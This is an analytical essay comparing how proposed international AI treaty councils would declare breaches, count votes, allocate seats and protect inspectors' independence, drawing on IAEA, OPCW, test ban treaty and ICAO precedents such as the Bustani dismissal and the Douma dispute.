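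The council could have considerable power over other countries. The United States and China could together declare France or Brazil in breach, and neither would have a vote. They could also amend the agreement for every party on their own. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would be in an especially awkward position. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does with the IAEA, but the council would have to approve those inspections, and China could veto them. Admitting more members to the council would not make it easier to find a breach, because each new member could also block a finding.

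The agreement and its council would also come only in the fourth of five stages that Scher and colleagues sketch. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration. In the second stage they would notify each other of large training runs, and in the third they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. Until the council exists, each government would have to judge the other's conduct for itself.

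### Proof, recusal and review

Neither text sets a standard of proof for declaring a breach. A challenge inspection requires "credible information" and a Protective Action requires "credible evidence", but the council can declare a violation on any evidence that persuades enough of its members. The OPCW's investigators, by contrast, announced their standard in advance.

Both texts simplify the question of intent. If anyone exceeds the limits without permission, the parties assume that the aim was to build superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to prove what the developers wanted. But the same aim is a condition for Protective Actions, so a company that exceeded the FLOP limit through a miscalculation could expose its country to them. A strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate, which should exclude many such cases, but the attacking state would make that judgment first.

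An accused council member also keeps its vote. This matters less on a council of 15, and drafters could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which keeps both the accuser and the accused out of its own council's decision on a challenge inspection. That rule would not work on a council of two, because excluding both members would leave nobody to decide, and excluding only the accused would leave its rival as the only judge. A two-member council would need someone from outside to break a tie, such as an arbitrator both governments had chosen in advance.

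An accused state has nowhere to appeal, because neither text contains a clause giving a court or tribunal jurisdiction, though Scher and colleagues mention the International Court of Justice in their commentary. The state also could not avoid enforcement by leaving the agreement. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Other countries may still take Protective Actions against it after it leaves.

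### When the council cannot agree

A deadlock in the IAEA Board or the OPCW Council usually benefits the accused state, but under both AI texts a deadlocked council could leave that state open to attack. Article XII lets any party take Protective Actions, without a prior finding by the council, on credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, and the target need not have joined the agreement. Except in emergencies, governments should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacking state must also explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop.

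The council reviews the action afterwards. A majority of the 15-member council could rule that an attack was unnecessary or disproportionate, but the United States or China could block a ruling against its own attack on the two-member council. The other parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" actions, but each would have to decide whether a particular strike was measured. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre on disputed evidence, the two governments would probably also disagree about whether the strike was measured, and the agreement names nobody who could settle the disagreement.

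Scher and colleagues answer that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers essential to its security. They argue that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to limit the use of force. They also hope that a timetable of hours and days will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. However, the timetable mainly binds the accused state, which must answer questions and open its sites. The council has no deadline for voting on an inspection or a breach, whereas the test ban treaty requires a vote on an inspection within 96 hours.

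The legal basis for Protective Actions is also doubtful. Both texts invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, even if the model might be dangerous. The Charter prevails over other treaties that conflict with it, and the parties to an agreement cannot give up the rights of a country that never joined.

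Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Afterwards, inspectors could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could likewise destroy the records needed to check the accusation.

### Certification, peer review and compute caps

Some proposals rely less on a council that condemns states. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose oversight of AI meets common standards. One of their models is ICAO, which audits how well governments oversee aviation safety and leaves it to other governments to restrict flights. Governments would enforce the new organisation's decisions by banning imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to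 them.

Under the certification scheme, a country would keep its access to markets only by showing that it met the standards, whereas under the MIRI texts an accuser has to persuade the council that a breach occurred. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a secret military project could continue in a certified country.

Trager and colleagues also draw on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Experts from other governments assess a country's laws and how well it applies them. The task force's plenary of all members then discusses the report and can decide, by consensus, to place a country with serious weaknesses on a public list. Listing hurts a country because banks become more cautious about doing business with it. An AI version would need comparable pressure, perhaps over access to chips. Peer reviewers would be better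 at judging a country's regulators than at finding a data centre that its government wanted to hide.

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes a ban on training above an agreed amount of computation but leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations. *Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI's leaders the same year, calls for something like the IAEA to inspect and audit the most powerful AI projects. It does not specify whether the agency's staff, a board of governments or someone else would decide that a state had broken the rules.

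## Voting rules and seats compared

Drafters who give a council the power to declare a breach must also decide how it counts votes and who sits on it. One way to compare the existing rules is to recount past council votes under other treaties' rules.

The table applies each voting rule to the IAEA Board's finding against Iran in June 2025, its referral of Iran in September 2026 and the OPCW Council's decision on Syria in July 2020. The headings give votes for, against and abstaining. Two Board members did not vote in 2025 and one did not in 2026. The numbers in brackets show how many yes votes each rule would have required on a council of that size.

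| Rule | Who uses it | Iran 2025 (19–3–11, 35 seats) | Iran 2026 (23–3–8, 35 seats) | Syria 2020 (29–3–9, 41 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority present and voting | IAEA Board | Passes (12) | Passes (14) | Passes (17) |
| Two-thirds present and voting | OPCW Conference | Passes (15) | Passes (18) | Passes (22) |
| Majority of all members | ICAO Council | Passes (18) | Passes (18) | Passes (21) |
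| 30 in every 51 members | Test ban treaty, to approve an inspection | Fails (21) | Passes (21) | Passes (25) |
| Two-thirds of all members | OPCW Council; test ban treaty, to find a breach | Fails (24) | Fails (24) | Passes (28) |
| Consensus | The two-member council in the November AI agreement | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reverse consensus | WTO, for panel rulings | Stands | Stands | Stands |

Governments knew the rule when they voted, so these results don't predict how they would have voted under a different one. The sponsors of the Iran referral may have stopped at 23 votes because they needed no more, and would have worked for a 24th if the rule had required it. TRT World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to take action on Syria sarin attacks* (2020) quotes the British ambassador, Peter Wilson, hailing a "resounding majority" after the 2020 vote, though the majority was only one vote more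 than the Council's rule required.

Whether the fraction is taken of votes cast or of all members matters more than its size. All three measures would pass if two-thirds of the votes cast were enough. So would the IAEA Board's 2011 finding against Syria, which passed by 17 votes to 6, when two-thirds would have required 16. But that finding would have failed under ICAO's rule, which requires only a bare majority but counts it from all members.

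### What an abstention does

The IAEA does not count abstentions as votes. Eleven governments abstained on the 2025 finding against Iran, which would still have passed by 19 to 14 if they had all voted no. Eleven also abstained on the 2011 finding against Syria, which would have failed in a 17 to 17 tie if they had all voted no.

If the required majority is a share of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote, so a government can help defeat a finding without openly defending the accused state. The OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) bar the Council from reconsidering a rejected proposal within four months unless two-thirds of its members agree, so a sponsor that calls a vote too early may have to wait months to try again.

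Under consensus, a government can let a decision through by staying silent, but a single objection stops it. Russia or China alone could have blocked both Iran measures under that rule. Murphy reported that Iran's mission to the IAEA complained in September 2026 that the Board had adopted the referral "nonconsensually", but the statute does not require consensus. Abstentions hardly matter under reverse consensus either, because a ruling stands if even one government wants to keep it.

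The IAEA Board could make findings harder to adopt without amending the agency's statute. Article VI.E lets the Board decide, by a majority of the votes cast, that additional categories of question require a two-thirds majority. If findings had required two-thirds of the votes cast, as the budget does, both Iran measures would still have passed.

Abstainers on the Board have more power to block a decision if they leave the room, because the Board needs 24 members present to take one. In June 2025 a walkout by the three opponents and 11 abstainers would have left at most 21. In September 2026 the opponents and abstainers together numbered 11, so they would have needed one more absentee. But walking out is much more conspicuous than abstaining, and a government that abstains to avoid taking sides may not want to do it.

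Russia has objected to counting only the votes cast. It argued that the OPCW Conference's 2018 decision on naming perpetrators was illegitimate partly because 82 states voted for it and 111 of the 193 members did not, as Orakhelashvili (2020) recounts in the *International Organizations Law Review*. But according to The Trench, only 24 of those 111 voted no, while 27 abstained, 56 had not registered for the session, and four were out of the room or had lost their vote over unpaid contributions.

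Counting every member, present or not, is more reasonable in the Council, because all 41 members keep permanent delegations in The Hague. Many smaller states have no permanent delegation there, so under the same rule in a conference of 193, states that were absent for lack of staff or travel money would in effect be voting for the accused.

### Votes to start an inspection and votes to stop one

An approval rule requires enough votes before an action can start, while a blocking rule lets the action go ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. The test ban treaty uses an approval rule for on-site inspections, which need 30 votes from its 51-member Council.

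An OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, preparations begin as soon as a member's request meets the formal requirements. The Council then has 12 hours to block the inspection, and doing so requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. It may block the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. Its deliberations must not delay the inspectors.

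Eleven members can therefore ensure that an OPCW inspection goes ahead by abstaining or being absent. Under the test ban treaty, 22 members can prevent an inspection in the same way. If the IAEA Board had split over an inspection as it did over Iran in June 2025, the 19 supporters would have been two votes short of the proportion the test ban treaty requires. Under the OPCW's proportion, the three opponents would have needed 24 more votes to stop the inspection.

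The Chemical Weapons Convention bars both the accuser and the accused from taking part in a decision to stop an inspection. This disadvantages only the accused, whose vote would have counted towards the 31 needed to stop it. The accuser would hardly have voted to stop an inspection it had asked for.

A blocking rule suits evidence that a state can move or destroy, because the accuser does not have to spend days collecting votes while the evidence is removed. But it also lets any member send inspectors to a rival's sensitive facilities almost at will. To limit this danger, the convention allows the inspected state to shield installations and information unrelated to chemical weapons, and to offer alternatives to full access. After the inspection, the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one and should pay some of the costs.

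The test ban treaty combines the two rules. Once inspectors have reported on their progress, they continue unless 26 members vote to stop them. Under both treaties, however, a finding of breach needs approval by two-thirds of all members. The WTO applies a blocking rule to verdicts, but only after an independent panel has heard both sides and given its reasons. If a council let an accusation stand unless nearly everyone rejected it, the accuser would in effect decide whether a breach had occurred.

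### Who gets a seat

Each of the four councils in the next table reserves between a third and two-fifths of its seats for states with relevant technology or political power.

| Council | Seats | Places tied to technology or power | Other places |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | 35 | 13 for states most advanced in nuclear technology | 22 elected, nearly all by regional quota |
| OPCW Council | 41 | 16, as a rule, for the largest chemical industries in each region | 25 by region |
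| Test ban treaty Council | 51 | At least 20 for states with relevant nuclear capabilities | The rest by region, through rotation or election |
| AI draft from *If Anyone Builds It* | 15 | 5 for the permanent members of the UN Security Council | 10 elected with regional balance |

Each year, the IAEA's outgoing Board names the ten most advanced members to the next Board, plus the most advanced member from each of the eight regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, and most of them cannot stand again immediately. An advanced state can therefore stay on the Board indefinitely, while most others have to take turns.

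According to Mayhew's history of the Board's composition, *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), this arrangement caused trouble from the start. The American draft of 1955 reserved ten of 16 seats for the main contributors of technology and nuclear material. Israel commented that no other major organisation used "so tortuous a method". Burma feared a monopoly, and India's delegate warned of a new "colonial situation" in the atomic age. Belgium, then one of the main producers of nuclear raw material, replied that without producers there would be no agency. The 12 countries that worked on the text settled on 23 seats, and later did not want to disturb this "delicate balance".

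They had good reason to expect that it would be hard to change. Members enlarged the Board in 1963 and 1973, but an amendment they adopted in 1999 to enlarge it again had still not entered into force in 2026. Another amendment, which created a place for China among the advanced states, took from 1984 to 1990. The allocation of seats in an AI agreement with a similar clause could be out of date within a few years, since leadership in AI can change much faster than in nuclear power.

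Egypt raised another objection in the 1950s, arguing that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. The IAEA statute does not define "most advanced", whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention ranks chemical industries by internationally reported and published data. Five of the 16 industry seats go to the Western group, four to Asia, three each to Africa and Latin America, and one to Eastern Europe. Each regional group proposes its own members and the Conference elects them.

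CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022) divides the seats on its future Council among six regions: ten each for Africa and for North America and Western Europe, nine for Latin America and the Caribbean, eight for South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East, and seven each for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and South Asia. At least a third of each region's seats go to states with nuclear capabilities relevant to the treaty. Regions can also consider how many monitoring stations a state hosts, its technical experience and its share of the budget. One seat in each region rotates in alphabetical order among the states that have waited longest, so even a state with no nuclear industry will eventually serve.

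Regional quotas give some members more weight than others. In 2021 the OPCW's Western group had ten Council seats for 29 members, while Africa had nine for 52, so the Western group had about twice as many seats per member. It was also the most united group on Syria, with 28 members voting for Syria's suspension and one abstaining. But even if all ten Western Council members vote together, they need at least 18 votes from other regions to reach the 28 required.

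The AI draft bases its reserved seats on existing political power. Russia would have a permanent seat whatever the state of its AI industry. South Korea and the Netherlands would have to win election, although their companies make memory chips and chipmaking machines that inspectors would track under the draft.

### Russia loses its seat at the OPCW

A large chemical industry does not guarantee a place on the OPCW Council. In November 2023 four countries competed for three Eastern European seats, and Russia came last behind Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania. The result left Russia without a seat for the first time in the organisation's history, according to AFP's *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023).

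Russia has stood and lost every year since. Its vote fell from 65 in 2023 to 56 in 2024 and 51 in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council* and *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. In November 2026 it won 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026).

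If a regional group agrees on its candidates, the election is a formality. *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW* (2025), by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, reports that the Eastern European group could not agree in 2025, so the choice passed to the whole membership. The convention reserves one Eastern European place for the country with the region's leading chemical industry, but only "as a rule", and it does not oblige other governments to vote for Russia, which has an obvious claim to that place. At the IAEA, where the outgoing Board picks the advanced states, Russia kept its seat and voted against both Iran measures.

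Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said after the 2026 election that a state that systematically breaks the convention cannot oversee compliance with it. A government can reasonably vote on that ground, but the OPCW has never formally found Russia in breach. The election let members exclude an accused state without examining the evidence.

Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that more than a third of the Council's seats now belong to countries with common military and political interests, and said this bloc would lead the Council (Telyashev, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). If his count is right, the bloc has at least 14 of the 41 seats. Fourteen votes are enough to block any decision of substance, including a finding against one of the bloc's own members, but only half of what is needed to pass one.

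Russia has lost its Council vote. Like any member not on the Council, it can attend Council meetings as an observer unless the Council closes them, and the chair may invite it to speak if the Council agrees. Russia still votes in the Conference, which decides on suspensions.

### Accused states and unpaid bills

The ICAO Council and the Montreal Protocol's committee exclude an accused member from their decisions on its case, but the IAEA Board does not. The OPCW Council excludes an accused member only from the vote on stopping a challenge inspection. When the Council later reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether there was a breach, the accused and the accuser both have the right to take part, and no rule removes their votes if they sit on the Council.

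The effect of the accused state's own vote depends on the counting rule. Under consensus it is a veto, so excluding the accused is essential. Under the IAEA's rule it is one no vote among those cast, so it could decide only a close case. If a finding needs a fixed share of all members, an absence has the same effect as a no vote, so excluding the accused changes nothing unless drafters also remove its seat from the total. None of these rules affects the votes of the accused state's allies.

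A similar problem arises when members fall behind on their contributions. At both the IAEA and the OPCW, a member that owes two full years' contributions generally loses its vote. This is why one member did not vote on the Iran referral in September 2026, according to UNB's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to Security Council for first time*. Under the IAEA's rule, that member was left out of the count. On the OPCW Council, it would still count as one of the 41 members, so its missing vote would have the same effect as a no. The referral fell one vote short of two-thirds of all members, so under the OPCW's rule the missing vote could have defeated it, if the debtor would otherwise have voted yes.

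### How few votes could condemn a state in the AI draft

The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It leaves all these questions open for its most serious decision. Its 15-member council needs ten members present and a "majority" to determine that a state broke the treaty. That could mean eight votes if all members count, or as few as six if only those present count. If only the votes cast count, three could be enough, with two against and five abstaining.

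Two provisions can be read as support for the higher number. The drafters wrote "present and voting" into the rule for technical changes, which suggests that they meant something else where they left it out. Another article requires "a majority of the Executive Council" for a challenge inspection, which most naturally means eight of 15. But the drafters did not repeat that wording for findings of breach, which could support the lower number instead. On that reading, the council could need more votes to inspect a data centre than to find its host country in breach. The test ban treaty requires fewer votes for an inspection (30) than for a finding (34).

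The draft also requires a two-thirds vote of the council, normally ten votes, to exempt safe uses of AI, such as medical technology, from its limits. It could therefore be harder for the council to permit a medical system than to declare the United States or China in breach and recommend military strikes on that country's data centres.

Both the accused state and its accuser could vote. The drafters write in their commentary, *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, that they drew on three articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including Article IX, but they did not copy that article's exclusion of the two sides. Even if the threshold for a vote were low, an accused state with five allies on the council could also block any decision if all six stayed away, because the nine remaining members would be too few for the council to act.

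## Keeping the fact-finders independent

A council votes on facts that its secretariat supplies, so a government that expects to lose the vote may put pressure on the staff. Most treaty bodies forbid this. Under Article VII.F of the IAEA's statute, the Director General and staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency". Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same rule and names "any Government" as a forbidden source. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter also binds the governments, which promise "not to seek to influence" the staff in their work. On taking office, the IAEA's Director General swears to follow the agency's rule, in words published as the *Oath of Office*.

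These clauses set no penalty and do not fully free the staff from governments. The IAEA's Director General is "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board, so a majority of the Board can give him orders, though a single government may not. In *IAEA safeguards under pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, makes a similar point and adds that difficulties arise when member states bring their wider political disputes into the agency's work.

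### Six kinds of pressure

| Pressure | Main safeguard | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or removing the head | Fixed term; removal only for grave misconduct, after a hearing | The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause on removal |
| Placing friendly staff | Recruitment on merit; no staff on loan from governments | Large contributors expect a share of the posts |
| Withholding money | Binding contributions; loss of vote for debtors | The penalty comes only after two years |
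| Rejecting inspectors | Time limits on objections; a council can respond to repeated refusals | A state can reject the most experienced people |
| Supplying selected intelligence | The secretariat's own samples, images and laboratories | Staff may not know what a government has held back |
| Pressing for softer or harsher wording | A published standard of proof; no government approval of reports | The head may choose the decisive word alone |

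The IAEA's statute puts efficiency, competence and integrity first in recruitment. It also requires "due regard" to members' contributions and to wide geographical spread, which gives the largest contributors a basis for claiming posts. Governments also lend experts to the agency and keep paying their salaries. This is a cheap way to get rare skills, but an expert who expects to return to a government job has a reason not to embarrass that government.

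Governments can use money to influence fact-finders in two ways. The IAEA's budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast on the Board, so 12 of the 35 members can block it. A large contributor can also act alone by withholding payment. It keeps its vote until it owes two full years' contributions, by which time the secretariat may have had to dismiss inspectors. American funding cuts have already hit the UN hard, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

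Pressure on wording is harder to trace. Mohamed ElBaradei's choice of "breaches" over "non-compliance" in 2003 suited the European governments negotiating with Iran, but he also had legal advice that he could use the word. Rafael Grossi, a later director general of the IAEA, acknowledged in Tehran in August 2020 that international politics put pressure on the agency, but insisted that outside forces did not influence it, according to Na in *Grossi, IAEA Director General*.

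### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000 the members renewed his appointment by acclamation for a second term, due to end in May 2005. But in February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked him to resign. It accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which could have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war.

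When Bustani refused to go, the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. It won only 17 of the 28 votes it needed, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference, where abstentions do not count. On 22 April 2002 the Conference dismissed him with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the governments present had voted to remove him. The Council's strict rule had protected him for only a month, because his opponents could take nearly the same question to a body with an easier voting rule.

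Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision that the tribunal could not review. In *Judgment No. 2232*, issued in July 2003, the judges rejected both arguments and set the dismissal aside. They called the Conference's reasons "extremely vague", since its decision referred only to a lack of confidence in him. They held that an unlimited power of dismissal would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". They accepted that grave misconduct might justify removing a head early, but only after that person had a chance to present a defence to an independent and impartial body.

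Bustani also told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The judges made no separate finding on the threat, though they wrote that the Conference "felt bound" to act at American insistence.

The ruling gave the independence clause legal force but did not protect the office. Bustani did not ask for his job back, and the OPCW had already replaced him. The tribunal awarded him the pay he would have earned until May 2005, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. The OPCW paid, so its members shared the cost of a dismissal that one of them had demanded.

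The OPCW's position had some merit. *Casenote*, a commentary on the ruling, stresses that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. A head who has done nothing wrong but has lost the trust of most governments will struggle to persuade them of anything. A treaty could allow for this by listing the grounds for removal and requiring an independent panel to hear the head before any vote. It should also require the same majority in every organ that can vote on removal.

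### The Douma dispute

The next challenge to the OPCW's credibility came partly from its own inspectors. On 7 April 2018 an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed 43 people. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which had no mandate to name perpetrators, reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Much of the argument since then has been about how two gas cylinders got to the scene. The Syrian air force was the obvious suspect if they had fallen from the air, but rebels might have staged the attack if someone had placed them by hand.

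In May 2019 a website critical of the OPCW published an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He found a "higher probability" that people had placed both cylinders by hand (Al-Bab, *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document*, 2019). A second critic, known only as "Alex", reportedly said that most of the Douma team considered the OPCW's reports "scientifically impoverished, procedurally irregular and possibly fraudulent". He also alleged efforts to exclude some inspectors and stop them from raising concerns (Al-Bab, *Leaked OPCW documents*, 2019). The Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019) sets out the views of a panel that took up the critics' case. Bustani, a panel member, called the evidence of irregular behaviour convincing.

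SABC News reported that Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, said the mission had left out Henderson's assessment because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's remit. This was a weak reason, because the mission had consulted three outside experts about the same cylinders.

An inquiry that Arias ordered into the leaks revealed a better reason. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) draws on interviews with 29 people and calls the two former officials it investigated Inspectors A and B. Inspector A, who wrote the assessment, had helped the mission from its command post in Damascus but was not a member of it. He had not seen all the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside experts' work. After the mission's leader told him to stop contacting outsiders, he recruited university professors,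 misled them into thinking the OPCW had engaged them, and gave them a USB drive containing highly classified material.

Inspector B belonged to the mission but never left the command post, because he had not completed the training for fieldwork. He had agreed in writing to the interim report, and he left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Both men refused to cooperate with the investigators, who concluded that both had seriously breached confidentiality but could not establish that either had sent the assessment to the website.

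The inquiry found that neither man had seen all the evidence behind the final report, which weakens their criticism of it. But the inquiry was about possible breaches of confidentiality, and the investigators did not publish a technical response to Henderson's engineering assessment.

Later findings went against him. In January 2023 the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian government had carried out the attack, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. The team concluded that at least one air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Its head presented the report to Security Council members in person (Oñate, 2023, *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*). The team was separate from the Fact-Finding Mission but part of the same secretariat,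 so its report was unlikely to persuade people who thought the secretariat was compromised.

The OPCW could have handled the disagreement better. Arias said that staff had expressed "diverse views" on Douma and that the organisation had weighed them against the evidence. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* grants that privacy may let staff speak freely, but points out that outsiders could not tell how the OPCW had arrived at a single official view. The Daily Herald reported that Arias said the two men were "not whistle-blowers" and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. After the inquiry, the OPCW announced more training on confidentiality, yearly declarations by staff and a review of its code of conduct, but none of these measures made it easier for a dissenting inspector to put an objection on record.

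The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, like the test ban treaty, allows inspectors to attach differing observations to an inspection report. If the OPCW had done something similar for Douma, it would have published Henderson's assessment as an annex to its report, with a reply listing the evidence he had not seen. Syria and Russia would have quoted the assessment, but they quoted the leaked version anyway, and readers would have had the reply beside it.

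### Iran and the IAEA

Iran put pressure on the IAEA in a way the rules allow. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state must consent to each inspector the agency assigns to it, and can withdraw that consent later. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors at once. Grossi said they made up about a third of the agency's core group of experienced inspectors for Iran and included experts in uranium enrichment. He condemned the decision but accepted that the agreement formally permitted it.

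When a state refuses an inspector, the agency can propose a replacement, but the replacement will know less about the sites. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board for a decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex offers firmer protection by limiting when a state can object. A state can object to names on the list of inspectors in advance, but it cannot have anyone removed from the team once it has notice of an inspection.

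After the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran's foreign ministry accused Grossi himself of writing a biased report that the attackers used as a pretext. Iran could not dismiss him, because the Board appoints the Director General, with the approval of the General Conference, for a four-year term. This protects an agency's head well against a single accused state. The Bustani case suggests that it would protect less well against a state that pays much of the budget and has many allies.

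Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General made the accusation of bias harder to answer. To win, a candidate needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member (Farge and Brunnstrom, 2026, *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*). Grossi therefore needed the consent of the United States, which had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and of Russia and China, which had voted against reporting Iran to the Council. On 18 November 2026, he held a news conference after an IAEA Board meeting. Two days later, the Security Council held its ninth informal poll on the candidates.

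He does not appear to be winning. Leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) gave him nine votes in favour and four against on 30 October. By the tenth poll, on 30 November, he had seven in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members. The Council had not chosen anyone by 4 December, but ABC News reported that most diplomats were now focused on Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates.

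None of this shows that Grossi changed a finding to win votes. His September 2026 report gave Western governments language they could use against Iran, which is unlikely to have helped him with Russia or China. But someone who suspects he was courting Washington could cite the same report. His oath forbids him to take instructions from governments, but a candidate who already knows what each government wants can try to please it without being instructed. A treaty could require the head to step aside on becoming a candidate for another international post, or bar the head from such posts for a few years after leaving.

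### Staffing an AI secretariat

Many of the people who best understand large AI systems work for the companies or governments that an AI treaty body would have to judge. A researcher who has left a company may still own shares in it, and a finding that stopped its largest training run would lower their value. The body could require staff to sell such shares before they start, and to stay off cases involving a former employer for perhaps two years. Staff would also need to wait before joining a company they had inspected, because the hope of a well-paid job there could influence them as much as loyalty to a former employer.

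Strict independence rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates. The person best able to recognise a disguised training run may be someone who managed a training run last year. One solution is to question such people as witnesses, as the International Court of Justice recommended for the parties' scientists in Pulp Mills, and keep them out of the group that writes the conclusions. Nationality rules raise the same difficulty, since barring every American from a case against the United States would exclude many of the best specialists. Teams of mixed nationality with published dissents may be more practical.

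Pay will be a problem too, since leading AI companies offer their best researchers far more than an international civil servant earns. Borrowing staff whom companies or governments continue to pay would solve the shortage but compromise the secretariat's independence. A special salary scale for a limited number of technical posts would be safer, though other staff might resent it.

With single fixed terms of five or six years, inspectors would not have to please a government to get their contracts renewed. Regular turnover would also do less harm than in nuclear inspection, because technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. However, it would send inspectors back to a job market where the largest employers are the companies they used to inspect. The secretariat would probably have to pay them during the waiting period before they could join those companies, or few would accept the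 terms.

An AI secretariat would also need its own laboratory. It would need an archive of declared training records, comparable to the OPCW's samples from Syria's declared stockpile, and enough chips to test models and check those records. Rerunning a short segment of a training run takes a small fraction of the computing used for the whole run, so the secretariat would not need as much computing power as the developers. But it should own its chips, because a cloud company under investigation could cut off access to rented ones or perhaps learn what the inspectors were checking.

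Other evidence, such as chip sales records and intercepted communications, would come mainly from a few governments, especially the United States. The secretariat could refuse to report a violation unless at least one important piece of evidence came from its own inspections, measurements or commercial satellite images. This rule would make it harder for a government to fabricate a case, but some real violations would go unreported because the only proof came from government intelligence.

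The same few governments would probably provide most of the secretariat's funding. If the treaty instead set a fixed rate for a levy on AI chips, and manufacturers paid it directly to the secretariat, no government could withhold that income in a dispute. The secretariat's budget would then depend on sales by an industry it might have to restrict, so it would need a reserve large enough to cover several years of weak sales.

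## Secret evidence and public findings

Even inspectors who are independent of governments have to persuade people who cannot see their evidence. A government or company opens its files only if it expects inspectors to keep the contents secret, but outsiders need to see some grounds for a finding before they believe it. A secretariat that promises more secrecy to those it inspects can therefore show less of its evidence to everyone else.

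### Who sees what

Under paragraph 5 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may share what it learns under the agreement only with the Board and the staff who need specific information. Under paragraph 8, a state can ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive nuclear plant designs on its own premises, so that the agency never holds a copy.

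The Chemical Weapons Convention has a Confidentiality Annex. A member can classify what it submits, and OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. If a leak leads to a dispute between a member and the OPCW, a commission set up by the Conference considers it. But the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a chemical company whose valuable process was leaked this way could not expect compensation from the OPCW.

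| Regime | What the public sees | What member governments also see |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Board resolutions, and reports that the Board releases or someone leaks | Restricted reports on individual states |
| OPCW | Attribution reports with some details removed | Other members' declarations and general results of inspections |
| Test ban treaty | Statements and summaries | All sensor data, raw or processed, and inspection reports |
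| Montreal Protocol | National totals and the Committee's reports | On request, the information behind a recommendation, including confidential details |

Journalists obtain IAEA reports on Iran so regularly that the reports' restricted status does little to keep them from the public. The public learned the agency's estimate of Iran's enriched uranium this way. Leaks let outside experts check the agency's reasoning, which probably makes its findings more credible. They also give an inspected state a grievance, and Iran has long complained that the agency fails to protect its information. When the Board formally decides to release a report, everyone gets the same text and no official has to break a rule.

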